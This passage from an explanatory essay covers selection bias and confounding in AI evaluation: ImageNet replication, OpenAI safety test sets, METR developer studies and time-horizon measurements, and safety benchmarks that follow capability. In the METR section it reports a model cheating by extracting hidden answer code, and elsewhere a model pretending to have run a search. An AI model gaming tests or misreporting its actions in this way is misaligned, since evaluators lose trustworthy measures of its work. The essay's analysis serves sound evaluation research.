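Noisy selection can also make models look worse on a new test. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs long used to test image recognition. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes a new test of 10,000 photographs, built by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test, and the best model's score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

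Recht and colleagues concluded that models scored lower on the new test because its photographs were slightly harder and the models did not generalize well to them. They thought it unlikely that the drop came from researchers tuning their models to the old test over the years, because the ranking of the models hardly changed and each point of improvement on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one.

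The new test's makers had tried to choose photographs as hard as ImageNet's. They asked roughly ten people whether each photograph matched its label, and called the share who said yes its *selection frequency*. They then chose new photographs with the same spread of selection frequencies as the old ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed why this did not work. A photograph that 60% of people would accept as a "throne" gets at least eight votes out of ten about one time in six. The candidates for the new test came from Flickr and included many doubtful pictures, whereas ImageNet's makers had already removed most of theirs. A new photograph with eight votes was therefore more likely than an old one to have received them by chance.

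In a simplified model that Engstrom and colleagues use, matching with *n* annotators gives a test in which a share *n* / (*n* + *c*) of the chosen photographs has the intended quality and the rest are no better than the unfiltered pool. The value of *c* is larger when the candidates are more alike. If *c* is 4, 29% of the photographs are no better than the pool with ten annotators, and 9% with 40. This can't be detected from the votes used for matching, because the matching itself makes them agree.

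Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected new votes, 40 per photograph. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the original study had reported 71% and 73%. Both figures rose, perhaps because the second study screened its annotators more carefully, but the new photographs now scored lower than the old ones instead of slightly higher.

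The average gap in accuracy was 11.7 points (±1.0). It fell to 5.7 when they reweighted the new photographs so that their distribution of new votes matched that of the old ones. Since 40 votes are still noisy, they then used the *jackknife*, which recalculates the result with one annotator left out at a time and uses the change to estimate what an unlimited number of annotators would have shown. This gave a gap of 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true selection frequencies gave 3.6 (±1.5). By that estimate, about eight of the 11.7 points came from the way the photographs were chosen. The rest could come from tuning to the old test or from some other difference between the photographs, and the data aren't enough to separate the two.

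They also found the bias in the original votes, which rules out a change of annotators as the cause. When they repeated the matching with only five annotators' votes per candidate, those five rated the chosen photographs 2 to 3 points higher than the annotators whose votes had been set aside. Both studies thus found that the new photographs were harder, and the evidence still counts against tuning as the main cause. But the models perform much better on new photographs than the original gap suggested.

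### Safety tests made from real conversations

OpenAI used to test its chatbots on a standard set of requests for forbidden content. When it released GPT-5, OpenAI said that recent models handled nearly all of these requests correctly, and that a harder set, Production Benchmarks, would replace the standard set. It described the conversations in the new set as representative of data from real use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) clarifies that the company built these tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and that the error rates do not represent average use.

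The addendum compares the versions of GPT-5 from 15 August and 3 October 2025. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% on conversations about emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published the same day as the addendum, reports a rise from 77% to 91% on suicide and self-harm. It also estimates how much the new version reduced undesired answers in real use, and how much less often clinicians saw such answers from it than from GPT-4o, an older model.

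| Reduction in undesired answers | Difficult test conversations | Real use (estimate) | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 90% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 95% | about 80% | 42% |

OpenAI's headline claim of a 65% to 80% reduction uses the estimates from real use. OpenAI deserves credit for that, since two of the three test results would have looked more impressive. But the estimates are shaky, because OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in only about 0.01% of messages, and software that searches for something so rare raises many false alarms.

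Selection may explain some of the gain on the difficult conversations. OpenAI ran the August version on the two new sets after building them, so its scores don't just repeat the failures that led to the conversations being included, which removes much of the luck. But if many of the cases came from the August version, the sets would still concentrate on its particular weaknesses, and a successor with different weaknesses would look better than it was. The estimates from real use, which don't depend on the difficult sets, suggest that a good part of the improvement was real.

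### Hard cases and everyday rates

A test made of past failures can show whether one model handles those cases better than another. This is useful when the cases involve suicide, but it doesn't measure how often either model fails in use. Suppose an old model fails in 1,000 of a million conversations, and a developer turns all 1,000 into a test. A new model fails only 100 of them, a reduction of 90%, but also fails in 950 of the conversations that the old model handled well. The new model fails 1,050 times in all, slightly more than the old one, and the test contains none of the 950 new failures.

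The two kinds of figure can differ greatly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 gave an unacceptable answer in 17.8% of the difficult conversations involving harassment. For ordinary conversations, it estimates that about 0.056% of replies would potentially break the harassment policy, which is about 300 times lower. Neither figure is wrong, but a reader who took the first as the risk in everyday use would greatly overestimate that risk.

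Difficult sets can also collect disputed cases, as the filtered language tests did. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on hateful content, compared with 94.3% for its predecessor, but OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate offensive text, which its policy allows.

The system card applies the same approach to factual errors, using conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per answer. If GPT-5.4 wrote many of the flagged answers, these gains may overstate the improvement in ordinary use.

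*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compares how well the difficult sets and a random sample of recent conversations predict a new model's behaviour after release. The random-sample method keeps each conversation up to a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. Among types of misbehaviour whose rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult conversations. The comparison rests on few cases, since it covers only categories of forbidden content, of which GPT-5.4 had nine. Still, the result is what one would expect if new models tend to do better on old failures whether or not they fail less often overall.

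### Correcting for the selection

The simplest correction is to rerun the old model on the selected items under the same conditions as the new one. In the example of the 1,000 prompts, the developer would then compare the new model's failure rate with 82% instead of 100%, and the useless safeguard would show no effect. Several reruns give a steadier baseline and cost little, so there is little excuse for using the failures from which the test was built as the baseline.

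A split-run correction selects items on one set of runs and scores them on another. Suppose the developer runs the old model ten times on all 1,000 prompts and keeps the prompts it fails in at least three of the first five runs. On those prompts, the failure rate is 90.2% in the first five runs and 89.3% in the last five. The error from selection is therefore 0.9 points instead of 18, and the developer avoids it altogether by reporting only the last five runs. Engstrom's held-out annotators served the same purpose.

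Neither method removes the disadvantage that comes from a model's consistent weaknesses, since the old model will fail those items every time. For that, the developer needs to filter with a model outside the comparison. It should not be a close relative of any model being compared, given how much Phang's filters penalized models with a shared origin. Because the ranking can depend on the filter, it is safer to repeat the comparison with several filters and see whether the result holds. (Comparing the new model with a control version that had the same training except for the safeguard helps too.)

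To estimate a rate in use, the developer has to add a random sample of ordinary conversations. The two tests can then be combined:

rate in use = share of old failures × new failure rate on them + share of other conversations × new failure rate on those

In the example of the million conversations, the overall failure rate is 0.1% × 10% + 99.9% × 0.095%, or about 0.105%. The second term contributes most of the total and is also harder to measure. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain only about ten failures, with a typical error of about three, so it could not reveal a small change in the rate. This is the best reason to keep the difficult set as well.

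Forecasts based on random samples can also be wrong. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behave differently. Across all 20 types of misbehaviour, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were on average no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same, although they did better than that assumption for most of the types whose rates changed substantially.

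Outsiders rarely have access to a company's recent conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) instead used a random sample of about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Nearly all the estimated failure rates were within a factor of 11 of the rates in actual use, which is close enough to tell common failures from rare ones but too rough to detect a failure rate falling by half. The estimates were much worse for failures involving tools and longer tasks, which are rare in the older conversations.

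A large random sample will usually miss the rarest failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then giving each of them less weight in the total. This could give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate from a sample of mostly difficult cases, if the developer knows how much more likely each conversation was to be sampled. The developer does not know this for a test set built from whatever failures came to its attention.

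## Missing participants, tasks and runs

Random assignment makes two groups alike, apart from chance, at the moment of assignment. If some developers never join the experiment, or withhold certain tasks beforehand, the comparison is still fair for the tasks submitted, but the result may not hold for other developers or for the participants' work as a whole. If cases drop out after assignment, for example because developers abandon tasks once they learn the assignment, the groups may no longer be alike and the comparison can become unfair.

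Suppose programmers take on 200 tasks and may use AI tools on half of them. In each half, 50 tasks take one hour and 50 take five hours. The tools make no difference, so both halves average three hours. If the programmers give up on half of the long tasks when they can't use AI, and the study counts only finished tasks, the no-AI average falls to 2 hours 20 minutes. AI then appears to make tasks take 29% longer.

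### METR's first developer study

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has run two experiments on whether AI speeds up experienced programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

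Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The 19% estimate adjusts for the forecast difficulty of each task. The unadjusted difference in average times was larger, at 34%, because the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder.

Fixing the tasks before the coin toss removed one source of error. Some earlier studies counted lines of code or completed changes, which can increase just because AI writes wordier code or developers split their work into smaller pieces.

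Abandoned tasks could have created a false slowdown, as in the example above. The developers had promised to finish everything, but they left 7 no-AI tasks and 6 AI tasks undone. Those numbers are nearly equal, and developers who finished all their tasks were still 21% slower with AI. The developers also deliberately dropped 24 other tasks, 11 of them because they proved too hard. If most of those 11 had been no-AI tasks, dropping them would have made work without AI look faster than it was. The developers said that the assignment had not influenced them, and Becker and colleagues reviewed the dropped tasks and found no sign that it had. This is decent evidence, though it relies partly on the developers' own account of their motives.

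Becker and colleagues were less sure about recruitment. People who rely heavily on AI may not have joined because they would have had to work without it on half their tasks. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one developer later said they would be unlikely to join again for that reason. The tasks were also smaller than usual because the study asked for ones that took two hours or less. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant accepted the result as plausible for "a selected kind of tasks" but warned against generalizing it further.

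### The second study and what developers kept back

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new developers (15% less to 9% more).

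METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part, as they did not want to do half their work without AI. The study therefore lacks the developers who expect the most from AI.

Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR in a survey that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If that estimate was right, AI would have cut the time for each of those tasks by 90%.

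METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to work without AI. It believes that higher expectations of AI explain most of the refusals and that the pay cut contributed. This is plausible, but the pay and the tools changed together, so the data can't show how much each mattered.

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. These tasks went missing after they were assigned, so their absence can distort the comparison even among the tasks that developers submitted.

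The effect of withheld tasks is easy to calculate. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of all tasks and 60% on the other half, and all tasks would take equally long without it. The mean saving is 35%. If developers withhold half of the high-saving tasks, then out of every 100 tasks, 50 low-saving and 25 high-saving ones remain, and the experiment finds a saving of

(50 × 10% + 25 × 60%) / 75 = 27%

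That answer is correct for the tasks in the experiment but too low for the developers' work as a whole. If developers withheld all the high-saving tasks, the measured saving would be 10%.

### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR argues that its estimate is probably a lower bound on AI's benefit, because the missing developers and tasks are likely to be those with the largest savings. It adds that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the error.

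The argument depends on developers having some idea of where AI helps. If their guesses were worthless, withholding tasks on the basis of those guesses would not bias the estimate. In the first study, developers expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down. The pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzed the second study's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a time saving of 6% overall, with 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% on the rest. The guesses therefore seem to contain some information, which supports METR's argument. The support is weak because TFD chose the one-hour threshold after finding that it widened the gap, and gave no margins of error.

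TFD also estimated a saving of 25% for the developer whom AI helped most. It estimated a total saving of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data. TFD offers this only as a rough exploration. The missing cases could be very different from anything in the data, like the task that takes 20 hours by hand.

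"Lower bound" here refers only to the likely direction of the selection error, and chance could still have made the estimated speedup too large. The intervals extend to 9% more time, so AI may have saved no time on the tasks developers submitted. Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Some produced work of different quality with AI, such as code with more or fewer tests. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this on conversations with them and calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

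### Ways to redesign the study

METR proposes six alternatives, three of which keep a randomised comparison. The most promising is a shorter, more intensive experiment, possibly with higher pay. It addresses the refusals directly, although a few intensive days may not resemble ordinary work.

METR could also set the tasks itself, so that developers couldn't withhold any. But the developers would then lose the familiarity with their own projects that made the first study realistic. This could change the result, since Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed developers more on familiar kinds of task.

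The last randomised option is to assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more reason to refuse to join. The estimate would also be less precise, because 57 developers provide 57 assignments instead of 800.

The other three designs lose fewer cases but give up the randomised comparison. Records of ordinary work include the heaviest users, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of agent transcripts. But developers choose when to use AI, so differences between the tasks they give it and the tasks they do by hand may confound the comparison. Testing AI agents on their own avoids reluctant participants, but it measures what the agents can do alone, not how much time they save a person.

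Questionnaires are cheap and can reach people who would never join an experiment. METR hopes that careful questions, combined with studies of how people spend their time, will give useful answers, but there are grounds for caution. METR published a report on Anthropic in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other, but METR still treated the staff's answers as very weak evidence, partly because people gave them with little effort in informal polls, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

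### Runs in which the model cheats

Researchers can also lose cases by discarding them after seeing what happened. Post-treatment selection means keeping or dropping cases based on something the intervention can change. *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects for Groups* gives an example from a randomised medical trial. Among patients who developed kidney failure, 30% of those who had received aggressive treatment had a heart attack, compared with 24% of those who had not. The treatment prevented kidney failure in some patients, so those who developed it despite treatment were an especially sick group, and their higher rate does not show that the treatment causes heart attacks. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), such a comparison does not generally measure an effect unless the treatment leaves the variable used for selection unchanged.

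Testers of AI models must choose how to score runs in which a model cheats. In June 2026, METR (2026) measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness, and the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those runs.

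| Runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long are the tasks that the model completes within the rules? |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How does the model do in the runs where it doesn't cheat? |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given | How long are the tasks that the model passes by any means? |

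Most readers want to know how well a model would do if it couldn't cheat, but none of these rules quite measures that. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at difficult tasks. It solves 20 honestly, fails 30 honestly and cheats in the other 50. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if those attempts are excluded and 70% if cheating counts as success. If it would have solved 5 of those 50 tasks without cheating, it would have scored 25%. Suppose also that the previous version never cheated and solved 25 of the same 100 tasks. The two versions are equally able, but the first rule shows a decline of 5 percentage points and the other two show gains of 15 and 45.

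If the testers have caught all the cheating, the first and last rules at least mark the limits, because the honest rate can't be below 20% or above 70%. Discarding the runs amounts to assuming that the model would have done as well on them as on the others. This is doubtful, since a model may cheat mostly when it is stuck. (Sorting transcripts by whether the model recognised a test raises the same difficulty.)

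METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, but it considers none of the three figures robust. They depend on which runs the reviewers identify as cheating, and METR believes that the wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. The highest figure is far beyond what the tasks can measure, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model probably wasn't far ahead of its competitors.

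### Human attempts that ended in failure

A time horizon also depends on how long people take to complete the tasks. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR paid skilled professionals to attempt them. Of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, 286 succeeded. For most of these tasks, METR left out the failed attempts and set the length at the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by very long times than an ordinary average.

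Suppose four people attempt a task. Two succeed, after 2 and 8 hours, and two give up but would each have needed 16 hours. Using the geometric mean, the successful times give a task length of 4 hours, while all four times would have given 8. A model that completes half of such tasks therefore gets a time horizon of 4 hours instead of 8.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be largest for long tasks, where people often failed more than half the time. The bias makes models look worse than they are and may hide some of their progress. They accepted it because estimating how the chance of success rises with time would have required many more attempts, and because many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom or a lack of expertise. The pay scheme also rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to tasks where money was easier to earn.

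Simply adding the failures back in doesn't solve the problem. When Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the humans the same way as for a model, it came to about 1.5 hours, although they had paid people to spend up to 8 hours on a task. They consider this artificially low. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a LessWrong post, illustrates the difficulty using a different time horizon, based on where a model's success rate crosses that of METR's human participants. If people with better incentives could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by this measure would be only 35.9 minutes.

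Another error has the opposite effect. The people METR hired did not know the projects, and in a small comparison they took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained the code. The models' time horizons would be much shorter if they were based on the maintainers' times. Many of the longest tasks have no measured times to correct. METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its revised set and estimated the rest.

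### Correcting for missing cases

The first safeguard is analysis by assignment, which keeps every case in the group to which it was randomly assigned. In a sample of screen recordings from the first developer study, developers did not use AI in 16% of the tasks where it was allowed, and used it in 3 of the 54 where it was not. Moving those tasks to the other group would have meant grouping them by the developers' choices instead of by chance. Becker and colleagues left them in place, so they measured the effect of *allowing* AI, much as a screening trial measures the effect of inviting people to be screened. However, the method needs a result for every case, and an abandoned task has no completion time. For a model's runs, the equivalent is to keep every run and decide in advance how to score cheating.

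A log of exclusions should list every task, its assignment, its forecast time and the reason for any loss. Readers can then compare the losses in the two groups, provided that the researchers record them honestly. Equal numbers of losses are reassuring but not conclusive, because the comparison is still unfair if developers drop ten easy tasks from one group and ten hard tasks from the other. *Revisiting the Analysis of Matched-Pair and Stratified Experiments* (2022) shows that without further assumptions, the difference between the remaining cases may not equal the effect for any group. The log can reveal withheld tasks only if it begins before the assignment, with a list of every task the developers plan to do.

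When results are missing, an analyst can still calculate bounds on the effect. Suppose a study assigns 100 tasks to be done with AI and 100 without, and records whether developers finish each within the forecast time. With AI, they report on 90 tasks and finish 63 in time, or 70%. Without AI, they report on 80 and finish 40 in time, or 50%, so the apparent gain is 20 percentage points. If all the missing tasks with AI were late and all those without it were on time, the rates would be 63% and 60%. In the opposite case, they would be 73% and 40%. The true gain in this experiment is between 3 and 33 points. These worst-case bounds assume nothing about why results are missing, but they work only for outcomes with known limits. A completion time has no maximum, so the analyst has to assume one.

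Becker and colleagues did something similar for 27 finished tasks that had not yet gone through review. They assumed an hour of further work for the tasks in one group and none for those in the other, then reversed the assumption. The estimated slowdown was 14% one way and 23% the other, so the missing review times could hardly explain it.

A method that the economist David Lee published in 2009 can give a narrower range. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains that the method estimates the effect only for cases that would produce a result under either assignment. It assumes that the intervention changes reporting in only one direction, so developers would also report with AI any task they would report without it. In the example, the 10 extra results with AI must then come from tasks that developers would have abandoned without it. The analyst doesn't know which 10 these are, so he calculates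 the rate with AI twice, first removing 10 successes and then removing 10 failures instead. The rate becomes 53/80 = 66% or 63/80 = 79%, and the gain over the 50% without AI is between 16 and 29 points. The assumption fails if, for example, an AI agent leaves some tasks in such a bad state that developers abandon them. Both kinds of bounds also need a margin for chance.

Neither calculation covers tasks that developers never submitted, unless the analyst knows how many there were. In the earlier example, developers withheld a quarter of all tasks and the experiment found a saving of 27%. If the saving on the withheld tasks is between 0% and 90%, the overall saving is between 20% and 43%. This range assumes that AI never slows anyone down, which the first study gives reason to doubt.

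Weighting replaces such a range with a single figure. If the analyst knows that developers submitted only half of the high-saving tasks, each submitted one can count twice, which restores the correct mean of 35%. This assumes that the submitted tasks resemble the withheld ones of the same type, and that the analyst can tell the types apart beforehand, for instance from the developers' forecasts. It also requires at least some submitted tasks of every type, so it would not work if developers withheld all the high-saving tasks.

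An analyst might weight the results to match the developers who use AI most, since they are missing from METR's study. *Selection on treatment in the target population of generalizabillity and transportability analyses* (2022) warns against choosing a target population based on who uses the treatment, because those people may differ from the population as a whole. For example, heavy AI users may work on newer and simpler projects. Weighting towards such projects would probably overstate how much AI helps programmers in general.

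## General capability and test familiarity as confounders

Even when no cases are missing, evaluators comparing a new model with an old one can credit the wrong cause for a difference in scores. Suppose a company adds honesty training to its new model, and the model scores 75% on a truthfulness test, up from 60% for the previous model. The new model is also larger, was trained on twice as much text and had more practice with multiple-choice questions. The 15-point gain reflects all these changes together. If the same new model would have scored 72% without the honesty training, that training accounts for 3 points of the gain and the other changes account for 12.

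Outsiders rarely get to test such a control version. Of the other changes, the two that matter most are greater general capability and greater familiarity with the kinds of questions used in tests, because almost every new release brings both.

### Safety scores that follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

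They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and spread, then calculated the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most between models. This sum is the model's capability score, and it accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' benchmark scores.

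For each safety benchmark, they then ranked the models by safety and by capability and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the correlation is 80%.

| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
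|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Better answers about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers closer to what people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Less discrimination in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | More resistance to prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
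| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful behaviour in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Less knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. MT-Bench therefore follows general capability about as closely as a typical capability benchmark does. This is unsurprising, since people prefer competent answers. The WMDP result follows almost automatically from the scoring, because a model scores higher when it gets more questions about dangerous subjects wrong.

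Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they tested were strongly correlated with capability, and that it was hard to guess which ones. The bias benchmark BBQ, for example, has one set of questions with too little information to answer and another with enough. The correlation between scores and capability was −37.3% for the first set and 76.8% for the second. The benchmark's makers had included the second set to check reading comprehension, but developers, including Google DeepMind, have reported results on it as evidence of safety.

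The choice of metric can have the same effect. Suppose one model is always 70% sure and right 70% of the time, while another is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated because their confidence matches their accuracy, but the second looks better on the Brier score, where lower is better, averaging 0.09 against 0.21. Across the chat models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, compared with 20.1% for a metric that measures only calibration error.

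These correlations describe models from 2024 and earlier, and they can change. ANLI, a language test built from examples that the best models of its time got wrong, may once have measured something other than general capability, but its correlation with capability had since reached 81.5%. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend reassessing safety benchmarks regularly as training methods change.

The estimates are also rough because they come from only 26 models. A measured correlation of 40%, which Ren and colleagues use as the upper limit for "low", has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to nearly 70%, even if the models are independent. The sample also ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of the time. Among models of similar ability, the safety ranking could depend much more on safety training.

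### Capability as a confounder or a cause

A safety gain can be real even if safety scores correlate highly with capability. If a more capable model repeats fewer myths because it knows more, its users hear fewer myths. Ren and colleagues accept this, and they advise safety researchers to work on problems that greater capability won't solve. But the correlation weakens the case for crediting a safety method with the gain, because a model with the method may also be more capable for unrelated reasons. Capability is then a confounder. For example, a developer with a large budget may buy both more computing power and more safety training.

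An analyst can try to separate the two:

gain credited to the method = observed gain − gain expected from capability alone

Suppose that among models without a certain safety method, safety scores rise 5 points per unit of capability. A new model with the method is two units more capable than an old model without it and scores 14 points higher. Capability alone would have produced 10 of those points, which leaves 4 for the method.

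This subtraction understates the method's total effect if the method itself made the model more capable. For example, teaching a model to check its reasoning might improve both its maths and its honesty. If the method caused one of the two units of added capability, it also caused another 5 points of the safety improvement, for 9 in all. The adjusted figure of 4 would still measure how much the method improves safety other than by making the model more capable. Ren and colleagues care mostly about this narrower effect, because more capable models can also do more harm. A company deciding whether to buy the method should care about all 9 points.

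Adjustment can also reveal an effect that is not visible in the raw scores. Suppose sycophancy gets 5 points worse with each unit of capability, and a new model that is two units more capable scores the same as the old one. Its training against sycophancy has apparently prevented a 10-point decline.

An analyst can't tell from the correlation which of these cases applies. The correlation also depends on a capability score that may be distorted, because familiarity with the test format raises scores on several of the 12 benchmarks used to compute it.

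### Practice with the kind of question a test asks

Training on the test task means training on material that resembles a benchmark's tasks but doesn't contain its test items. The practice is open and permitted. Some developers add question-and-answer examples to the pretraining data, and others choose the training data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) estimated how much this practice contributes to apparent progress. They tested 56 *base models* on two benchmarks, MMLU and the maths test GSM8K. Base models have learned from large amounts of text but have not yet been trained further to become chatbots. The researchers divided the models into those from before November 2023 and those from after, because developers' technical reports began to mention such practices around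 then.

Newer models often have more training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train them, so a simple comparison of averages would mix compute with everything else. The researchers therefore fitted this equation:

accuracy = chance + *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θ* × *N* + error

*C* is the training compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of *tokens* (pieces of text) in the training data. Below the threshold *c*, accuracy is at chance, and above it accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. *N* is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones. The coefficient *θ* is therefore the average advantage of newer models at the same compute, which was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

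They then gave every model the same extra training and tested it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths examples. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, leaving a difference of about half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers favoured the newer models by choosing the best learning rate for each, the difference on MMLU moved only from −0.5 to 0.5 points.

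At equal compute, models trained on both English and Chinese text outperformed those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. This advantage also disappeared after equal task training, so a developer who overlooked the same confounder could have wrongly concluded that Chinese text improves reasoning.

### Two experiments that recreate the gap

If practice explains the newer models' advantage, giving older models that practice should produce a similar advantage. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the older models with copies that had received the task training. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' leads. Further task training for both groups reduced the difference to 0.6 points on each benchmark. This shows that practice can create such a gap and that the correction can remove it, but it doesn't prove that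 practice created the original gap.

The other experiment changed the form of the questions in ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks with four possible answers to each question. Both are usually scored by *cloze* evaluation, in which the prompt omits the answer list. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question and takes the most probable one. Newer models had no significant advantage under this procedure. When the researchers listed the four answers and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag.

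The reverse change, putting MMLU questions in cloze form, shrank the newer models' lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. If these models had just known more, they should have had a clear lead in both forms. The result is also evidence against memorized test questions as the main explanation, but weaker evidence, because a model might recall an answer only when the question appears in its familiar form.

The researchers also estimated how much of the newer models' advantage came from task training and how much from everything else. Apart from task training, being newer changed scores by −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K. The GSM8K estimate has a standard error of 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a real improvement of up to about 6 points. The calculation assumes that the extra training brought every model to the same level of practice, and that practice after the initial training works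 much like practice during it.

### What the result leaves open for current models

The newest models in the study date from June 2024 and the largest had 70 billion parameters, so the conclusion may not extend to current models, which often spend a long time reasoning or use tools. Equal task training also did not remove every gap within the study. Before this training, newer models led by 1.4 to 3.6 points at equal compute on five harder benchmarks. Afterward, the lead fell to 0.2 points or less on two benchmarks, but it remained significant on MMLU-Pro (2.4 points, down from 3.6) and on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark (1.3 points, down from 1.6).

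Those remaining leads could be real progress, or they could come from training material that didn't match the test well. MMLU-Pro has ten possible answers per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers removed six wrong answers from each MMLU-Pro question, the lead after task training fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. This supports their suspicion of a mismatch, but the smaller lead could still be partly real progress.

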